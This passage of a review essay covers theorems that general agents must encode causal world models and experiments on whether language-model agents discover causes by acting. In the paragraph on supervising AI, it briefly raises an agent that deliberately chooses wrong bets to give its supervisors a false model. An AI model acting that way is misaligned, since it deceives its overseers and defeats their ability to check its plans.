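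Recovering a causal model from an agent's decisions also does not by itself show that the agent had learned it. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor adapts to a changed population by trying treatments at random and observing the results. An observer could recover the causal graph from this doctor's eventual decisions too, but the doctor needn't have known it beforehand. The conclusion about learning applies only to agents that adapt without new experience, as Richens and Everitt specify.

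### New goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The agent's actions now affect the environment, as in a Markov decision process. The environment has finitely many states, the agent always sees the current state and can reach any state from any other, and the transition probabilities never change.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. The number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*. A goal may also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ at depth $n$ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$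 times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would succeed half the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 succeeds at least 45% of the time.

The proof extracts one transition probability at a time by offering the agent a choice of bets. Suppose that an old burner warms a cold room within an hour 70% of the time. The agent has to carry out ten trials. In each one, it gets back to a cold room, lights the burner and sees whether the room is warm an hour later. It can meet its goal in either of two ways:

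- switch the burner on right now, and then get at most $r$ successes in the ten trials
- leave the burner off right now, and then get more than $r$ successes

The agent can't influence how the trials turn out, so its only real choice is which bet to take, and its first action reveals that choice.

| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ successes | Chance of more than $r$ | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
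| 5 | 15% | 85% | Off |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Off |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | On |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | On |

An optimal agent switches bets at $r = 7$. It would do this only if the burner's true probability of success were between about 0.65 and 0.74, so an observer who sees the switch learns the probability to within 0.1. More trials narrow the range. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the complete transition function, which is a world model in the usual sense. For each transition, the agent has to be competent only at this family of bets, not at every goal of the same depth.

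If the agent has a failure rate $\delta$ and the true probability is $p$, the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the goal's depth. Ten trials have a depth of 21, because each trial consists of two subgoals and the first action adds one more. With $p = 0.7$ and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, gives an error of at most 0.065 at depth 1,001. Anything that achieves goals that long, even unreliably, must have accurate information about its environment.

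The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If a transition has a probability of one in a thousand, then at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 the permitted error is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent may not have to learn such transitions at all, which matters if the rare event is dangerous, such as an explosion.

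### The 20-state experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. In this version, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the burner works 70% of the time, ten successes in a row are slightly more likely than three failures in a row, but much less likely than two failures. As before, the point at which the agent changes its preference gives an estimate of the probability.

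The agents first took between 500 and 10,000 random steps in the environment. The average error of the recovered probabilities then depended on both the length of this experience and the depth of the goals:

| Maximum goal depth | Error after 500 steps | Error after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Longer goals hardly improve the estimates from the less experienced agents, probably because the remaining error is in what the agents learned, which longer goals can reveal but not correct. In a rough calculation, 500 random steps sample each of the 100 combinations of state and action about five times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from five samples gives an average error of about 0.14, compared with about 0.03 from 100 samples.

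All these agents failed completely on at least some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any failure rate below 1. The procedure still worked, because their average performance was good, which is encouraging for its use on imperfect agents. But every agent in the experiment had estimated an explicit model from its random steps and used it to plan. The experiment shows that an observer can recover such a model without looking inside the agent, but it provides no evidence that an agent trained without an explicit model would develop one.

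### Agents with only immediate goals

In the same paper, Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals must all be met at the next step can be optimal for every such goal while its policy places no limits on any transition probability.

This is because these goals require only a ranking of the actions. To make a cold room warm by the next hour, the agent needs to know only that lighting the burner is more likely to work than leaving it off. It makes no difference whether the chances are 80% and 0% or 8% and 7%. The proof uses an extreme case in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so the choices are compatible with any probabilities.

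Even so, an agent of this kind usually needs some causal knowledge, because it has to know which action does more to bring about each result. Similarly, an integral controller has to know the direction of its effect. The sizes of these effects start to matter when the agent has to compare sequences of uncertain steps.

### Why new environments demand more

A complete transition function still leaves out some causal facts. Suppose lighting a boiler warms both the pipes and the room within an hour 90% of the time, and otherwise warms neither. An agent that knows this can plan for any goal that involves the boiler, the pipes and the room. But the transition function is the same whether the boiler warms the room through the pipes or through a separate air duct.

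Once a plumber disconnects the pipes, lighting the boiler still warms the room 90% of the time if the heat comes through the duct, but never if it comes through the pipes. An agent with a perfect transition function for the house as it was before can't tell which will happen, but under the theorem about new environments, an agent must know.

| | New environments | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | How the environment works | What the agent has to achieve |
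| Do the agent's decisions affect the environment? | No | Yes |
| What the agent's choices reveal | The causal graph and its probabilities | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action |

Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. The transition function is still partly causal, because it gives the results of the agent's own actions, which are interventions. It can also show some of the links between other variables if those links take time to act. An agent that checked the house every minute might find that the room warms up only after the pipes do, and more slowly when they are cooler. The transition function misses the links between variables that change within a single step. Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge new goals require.

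### Agents that randomise

A probability can be inferred from the bets only because the agent commits to one of them. Richens and colleagues assume a deterministic agent that sees the complete state, but many learning algorithms produce policies that choose at random among several actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, a mathematical paper by Cifuentes from February 2026, removes both assumptions.

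A randomising agent must have a failure rate below one half. Some limit like this is necessary because an agent that knows nothing about the burner can toss a coin to choose between "at most $r$" and "more than $r$", and it will win half the time, whatever $r$ and the true probability are. Since even the best possible agent can do no better than win every time, the coin-tosser's failure rate on these bets is never above one half.

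Below one half, the agent has to lean towards the better bet whenever the difference between the two is large enough. With a failure rate of 0.1 and the burner from before, it must bet on "at most 7" at least 74% of the time. The observer now looks for the value of $r$ at which the agent's preference changes, rather than for a single switch. With $N$ trials, Cifuentes proves the bound

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

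For the burner, with a failure rate of 0.1 and 50 trials (a depth of 101), this gives a bound of about 0.11, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent. Randomising therefore makes an agent's knowledge harder to extract, but the agent still needs that knowledge.

Cifuentes also weakens the requirement of generality. The burner goal offers 1,024 alternative sequences, one for every possible pattern of ten successes and failures, whereas each goal in the new version offers only two. The number of goals the agent has to master still grows exponentially with depth, but in the original theorem it grew as an exponential of an exponential.

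### Is there a model-free path?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and they present this as an answer to Brooks. Brooks's robots are not counterexamples, because each did only a few things and the theorem concerns agents with many goals.

The phrase "model-free path" conflates how an agent learns with what it ends up knowing. The theorem doesn't rule out producing a general agent with Q-learning or any other model-free method, but it implies that an observer could recover transition probabilities, and therefore a model of the environment, from the resulting agent.

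Richens and colleagues would reply that the theorem removes a main reason for using direct methods, because a designer can't use them to avoid the difficulty of modelling the world. They are right about how much information an agent has to acquire. But Sutton and colleagues defended direct methods on computational grounds, which the theorem doesn't address. Explicit models may well be the better choice, but the case for them still has to rest on benefits such as how much experience they save.

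An observer can also recover a model from an agent that never uses one. An agent could answer the ten-trial bets from a list that gives "off" for every $r$ up to 6 and "on" from 7 up. The observer would infer a probability of about 0.7 from this list, although the agent contains no such number and never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues accept this. Their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but they make no claim about whether the agent plans with it or in what sense the agent knows it.

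The list is an unlikely design for a general agent because the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no machine could store an answer to each. A competent agent of limited size has to compute its answers from something more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. But this argument relies on limited storage, as does Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem, and neither of the newer proofs assumes such a limit.

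The recovered model is still much more than the beliefs that Virgo and colleagues ascribe to a thermostat. Those beliefs depend partly on an observer's choices, whereas any two observers who follow the burner-bet procedure will get the same numbers, which are close to the real probabilities. But the procedure uses only behaviour, so it can't locate the model inside the machine. Richens and colleagues point out that a network's policy is a function of its internal activity, so the information must be somewhere in the network. It might be spread over the network's responses to thousands of different goals.

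It is harder to tell whether real agents meet the competence condition. The failure rate compares an agent with the best possible one, so measuring it exactly requires knowing how well the best one would do. That is feasible in an environment with 20 states but not in a city. The burner bets also depend on the agent repeatedly returning to exactly the same state. A robot that can break beyond repair may be unable to return to an earlier state, and one with a detailed camera image will hardly ever see the same state twice. Richens and colleagues chose the simplest nontrivial environments and expect general competence to be even harder to achieve in realistic ones, which is plausible, though the theorem doesn't prove it.

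Richens and colleagues also hope the result will help people supervise AI systems. If an agent understands some domain better than its supervisors do, they could extract its world model and use it to check the agent's plans. The model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable, which is when supervision matters most. But the method needs several bets for each combination of state, action and next state, and even the small test environment has 2,000 combinations, so the researchers call for methods that scale better. Supervisors would also have to be confident that the agent was pursuing the goals they set it. An agent that deliberately chose the wrong bets would give them a false model, and its answers might not reveal this.

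The most important gap in the argument for "no model-free path" is that it does not cover agents that learn as they go. In the burner goal, the agent has to choose its bet with its first action, before it has lit the burner. An agent that had never seen a burner, but could learn its success rate from a few dozen attempts, would do badly on this goal. Most people would still call that agent capable, and perhaps more general than one that knows a single house perfectly. Ashby's homeostat and Nussbaum's controller are primitive examples of machines that learn this way.

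Richens and colleagues acknowledge that where nobody can learn a good model of a domain in advance, no agent can be sure of achieving goals that take many steps from the start, and it will have to learn partly while acting. Once such an agent performs well on many goals, the theorem applies to it and an observer could recover a model. Before that, its progress depends on how well it finds out what its actions do.

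## Do language-model agents discover causes by acting?

Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, which includes many causal claims. A model can therefore state correctly that smoking causes cancer without being able to discover a cause for itself. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, argue that a model's causal claims have no clear origin, since a claim may reflect the data the model was given, a common belief in its training text, the wording of the question or an explanation it made up. They advise researchers to let language models help choose and run formal discovery algorithms, but never to let the models themselves add an arrow to a causal graph.

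This advice concerns the analysis of existing records, but a language-model agent, a program in which the model also chooses actions, could in principle check its beliefs by experiment. Researchers usually test this ability in artificial worlds with hidden rules, where remembered facts are little help.

### Learning to experiment from records

Pearl has argued that a system that only fits recorded data learns only associations, however well it fits the data. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) replied in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the data can include other people's experiments, whose results still show the effects of interventions when a learner only reads about them. A learner could also copy the experimenter's method, which is to set each variable in turn, see what changes, and use the results to reach a goal. Setting the variables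 and recording the effects is a fixed routine, so it is easy to imitate. Carrying out this routine on a new system gives the learner the information it needs, even if its training data never included a system like that one.

Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a neural network that learned only by imitating an expert's recorded actions. Each record showed a different system of five variables, A to E. The expert set every variable once and then chose the best action for raising one of them. In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test systems, the strongest influence on E ran through D, and the network still earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations.

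Here the expert learned about each system from experiments that were in the record, so the imitator had the same information. This is why the result doesn't conflict with the earlier example of two boxes. The expert in that example knew something the imitator couldn't see, so the imitator drew a false conclusion when it treated its own guess as the expert's choice.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward, by making one object unique in some way and checking whether picking it earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features mattered. Chinchilla could then solve cases where the third one mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. The researchers had also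 selected the examples that worked best for the two familiar features. So a passively trained model could extend an experimental strategy it had been shown, but this does not establish that it could devise one.

### One object or two

The blicket machine from research on children is a harder test, because the agent has to plan its own experiments to work out which objects are blickets and which rule the machine follows. Under a *disjunctive* rule, any one blicket lights the machine. Under a *conjunctive* rule, the machine lights only when all the blickets are on it.

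In 2025, researchers found that language-model agents reliably inferred disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones. They reduced the models' bias by sampling hypotheses explicitly and eliminating them one by one. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) point out that adults also tend to fail on conjunctive rules, while young children explore with less bias.

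*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 102 adults on a four-object version. Each adult played under one rule, and each model played 24 games under each rule. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both the right objects and the right rule.

| | Correct, disjunctive rule | Correct, conjunctive rule | Average tests in correct conjunctive games |
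|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% | 12.0 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on conjunctive rules. Samiei and colleagues chose the "top" adults for their perfect scores, so it means little that even strong models generally stayed below them, though the paper stresses this result. They also write that models don't consistently gain from choosing their own tests, but every model in the comparison chose its own. The 24 games were six arrangements played four times each, at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly the same each time, so they provide less evidence than 24 independent trials.

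Samiei and colleagues attribute the gap between the rules to the evidence, because a conjunctive rule takes more tests to identify. But it takes more tests only if the learner starts with single objects. Suppose A and B are the blickets and the learner tests each of the four objects alone. Under a disjunctive rule, the machine lights for A and for B, and only one of the 32 combinations of blickets and rule fits the results. Under a conjunctive rule, it never lights, and 12 combinations remain. If the learner instead tests all the objects except one, leaving out a different one each time, the conjunctive rule becomes easy to identify. The machine stays dark only when A or B is missing, so four tests are enough. A learner who tries both series needs at most eight tests to find two blickets.

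The successful adults used about 11 tests, although they explored before anyone told them that only two rules were possible. Adults who only watched another person's tests did worse. Under the conjunctive rule, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who chose their own tests. Adults ran an average of 9.6 tests under the conjunctive rule and 6.4 under the disjunctive one. Children in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) took about 12 actions under either rule.

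### When the rule changes

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, solved every standard blicket game that Alderete and colleagues gave it, under both conjunctive and disjunctive rules. They had told it in advance that the rule would be one of these two, which may have removed much of the bias. To make the task harder, they changed the rule during the game without telling the agent. At first, A and B together lit the machine. After they had lit it a set number of times, the machine required C, D and E together.

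The experiment compared three agents, all using Sonnet 4.5. The first had only a description of the task. The second also had a plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the evidence, and verify the answer. The third had the plan and a set of monitors, which used a smaller model to check the recent steps for signs of trouble. If the smaller model judged that a previously reliable rule had stopped working, the program told the agent that the rule seemed to have changed and added a stage for investigating this.

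Each agent played 50 games. An agent was automatically right if it answered before the rule changed and automatically wrong if it answered just as the rule changed.

| Agent | Answered before the change | Answered just as the rule changed | Lit the machine again after the change | Correct among these | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added structure | 13 | 7 | 30 | 22 | 35 |
| Plan | 3 | 14 | 33 | 31 | 34 |
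| Plan and monitors | 4 | 3 | 43 | 41 | 45 |

The plan helped agents find the new rule if they kept going, but it also led more of them to trigger the change and then answer too soon. The monitors mostly prevented this. Eight agents without a plan kept going but still failed, and each answered that all five objects were blickets. They had noticed the change but hadn't removed the objects one at a time to see which were unnecessary.

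Alderete and colleagues, of the company Amigo AI, conclude that added structure can enable agents to revise their hypotheses in a way that larger models would not. The experiment doesn't support the comparison with larger models, because it used only one main model. The designers also knew that the rule would change and wrote a monitor to detect that change, which gave the agent a strong hint. The structure didn't reliably help with other surprises. When the right objects lit the machine only 70% of the time, agents got 73% to 77% of games right with or without the structure, even though a monitor for randomness usually fired. When the order of the objects mattered, agents with the full structure succeeded in 30% of games and those without it in 20%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

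### A new causal model in every game

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) is a test environment that replaces the machine with a laboratory of imaginary crystals. Each game has a new causal graph with three to seven variables and a numerical equation for each effect. The agent gets two earlier records and can then experiment on one crystal by shifting one property at a time. It has 12 experiments when there are four variables and 24 when there are seven. Finally, it must calculate the frequency of a second crystal, whose other properties it can see, and state the causal graph.

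The percentage of frequencies that each model got right fell as the graphs grew:

| Model | 3 variables | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning effort) | 100 | 94 | 92 | 80 | 64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90 | 48 | 18 | 24 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 with reasoning | 96 | 52 | 36 | 34 | 36 |
| Qwen3.5 without reasoning | 72 | 52 | 22 | 20 | 22 |

With seven variables, GPT-5.2's graphs contained an average of 4.8 missing, extra or reversed arrows, when the true graphs had about ten arrows.

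Yang and colleagues emphasise that correct predictions often came with poor graphs. In one setting with six variables, GPT-5.2 received 20 records and no experiments, and it predicted 92% of the frequencies correctly but named only 32% of the true arrows. With 5 records and 20 experiments, it found 78% of the arrows but predicted only 80% of the frequencies correctly. Without experiments, every arrow it named was correct, and it found all the arrows pointing into the frequency. Since the second crystal's other properties are visible, predicting its frequency requires only the equation for frequency. GPT-5.2 had learned the part of the causal model that its task needed, much as an agent with only immediate goals does not need exact transition probabilities.

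When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the results of well-chosen experiments instead of letting it choose its own, its accuracy rose from 48% to 90% with four variables, so many of its errors had come from choosing experiments poorly. With six variables, accuracy rose only from 24% to 44%. It still got most answers wrong with good data, which suggests that it also failed to infer causes correctly from the results.

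Successful and failed runs both left about half their experiments unused, so stopping early does not distinguish them, though Yang and colleagues also blame it for failures. Unlike successful runs, failed runs ended with equations that contradicted the agent's own data. Requiring GPT-5-mini to check its equation against the data before answering raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%, but that is only six more successes in 50 games and could be luck. The instructions may have made these contradictions more likely by telling agents to derive the equation by causal reasoning and not to fit it to the data, even though fitting works well for a linear equation with no noise and no hidden influences.

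### Gathering evidence and using it

Biologists can sometimes relieve a disease without knowing its cause. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on simulated organisms, each with 20 genes in a hidden network, three external signals and three measurable traits. One fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, makes the traits abnormal. The agent can raise, lower or block gene activity and switch on signals. It then has to name the fault and propose a change that restores the traits.

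Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 11 and Sonnet 7. An agent can restore an organism without correctly diagnosing it because changing a gene further along the network can compensate for the fault, just as an integral controller cancels a draught it can't sense.

Running too few experiments does not explain the agents' wrong diagnoses. The models averaged between 7 and 24 experiments per session, and those that ran more tended to diagnose better, but within each model, longer sessions were no more successful than shorter ones. The agents chose their experiments poorly. Only 24% could separate the true fault from some alternative, compared with 19% of experiments chosen at random. Even so, in 91% of the sessions where such an experiment existed, the agent ran at least one before giving its diagnosis. It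 was right in only 30% of these sessions. In one case, an agent suspected a gene and tested it in three ways, and each result favoured the true fault instead. After 14 more experiments, the agent still blamed the gene, though its repair worked despite the wrong diagnosis.

The 91% figure makes the agents look worse than they were. An experiment that rules out one alternative may leave others. Gogleva and colleagues also used the network's full wiring, which the agents never saw, to work out which experiments were informative. Without it, an agent can't easily tell what a result implies.

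A better comparison comes from giving all seven models the same records, nearly all from Opus 4.6 sessions, with varying amounts of help.

| What the model had | Accuracy, from worst to best model |
|---|---|
| The record, two possible faults and the results each one predicts | 88–100% |
| The record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| The record alone | 37–77% |
| Only its own investigation | 9–58% |

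The last two rows show that models did better with Opus 4.6's records than with their own, so some of their errors came from poor exploration. One model got 77% right from the records alone, so the records contained enough information for most of these cases, and the models that scored far lower had failed to use it. The first two rows suggest that models could match a result to a prediction but had trouble working out what result each fault would produce. With two candidates, guessing would be right half the time, and the weakest model did hardly better.

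Models also tended to treat noise as evidence. When the results expected under two faults differed by less than the measurement error, the models usually picked the fault whose expected result was closer to the measurement instead of concluding that the experiment couldn't distinguish them.

Agents identified the causal gene in 71% of sessions in which they had both raised and lowered it, and in 4% of sessions in which they had changed it in only one direction. Testing a gene in both directions could make a cause easier to recognise. But Gogleva and colleagues acknowledge that agents could also be testing a gene more thoroughly when they already suspect it.

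Sometimes the available evidence is misleading. In one game in *CausalGame* (2026), the agent sees only the drones that survived, so a correlation among survivors can point to the wrong design. None of the agents tested there showed reliable causal thinking, though some could achieve high ratings by luck.

### Unknown rules and unknown goals

In the blicket, crystal and gene tasks, the agent knows what it has to find out. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, the agent isn't told the goal, so it has to act to learn both what its actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games.

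When the foundation released the test in March 2026, its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. An April revision put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to the foundation's page *Claude Opus 5*. In September, the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The score depended on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the text available to it at each step.

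Scores therefore rose from under 1% to 62.7% in six months. The 99.9% score is from the same day as the 62.7% score but used a different harness. The difference suggests that many of Astra's remaining failures came from losing track of earlier evidence, though the scores alone can't show this.

All the models in the blicket, crystal and gene studies are older than Opus 5 and Astra. Opus 4.6 diagnosed more gene faults than any other model in that study, yet it scored only half a percent on ARC-AGI-3, so the error rates in these studies are a poor guide to what the newest models can do. But an agent might also win a game the way Opus 4.6 repaired its organisms, without knowing why its actions worked. To test for this, researchers could stop a game shortly before the end, ask the agent what each action would do in situations it hasn't met, and run the game to check.
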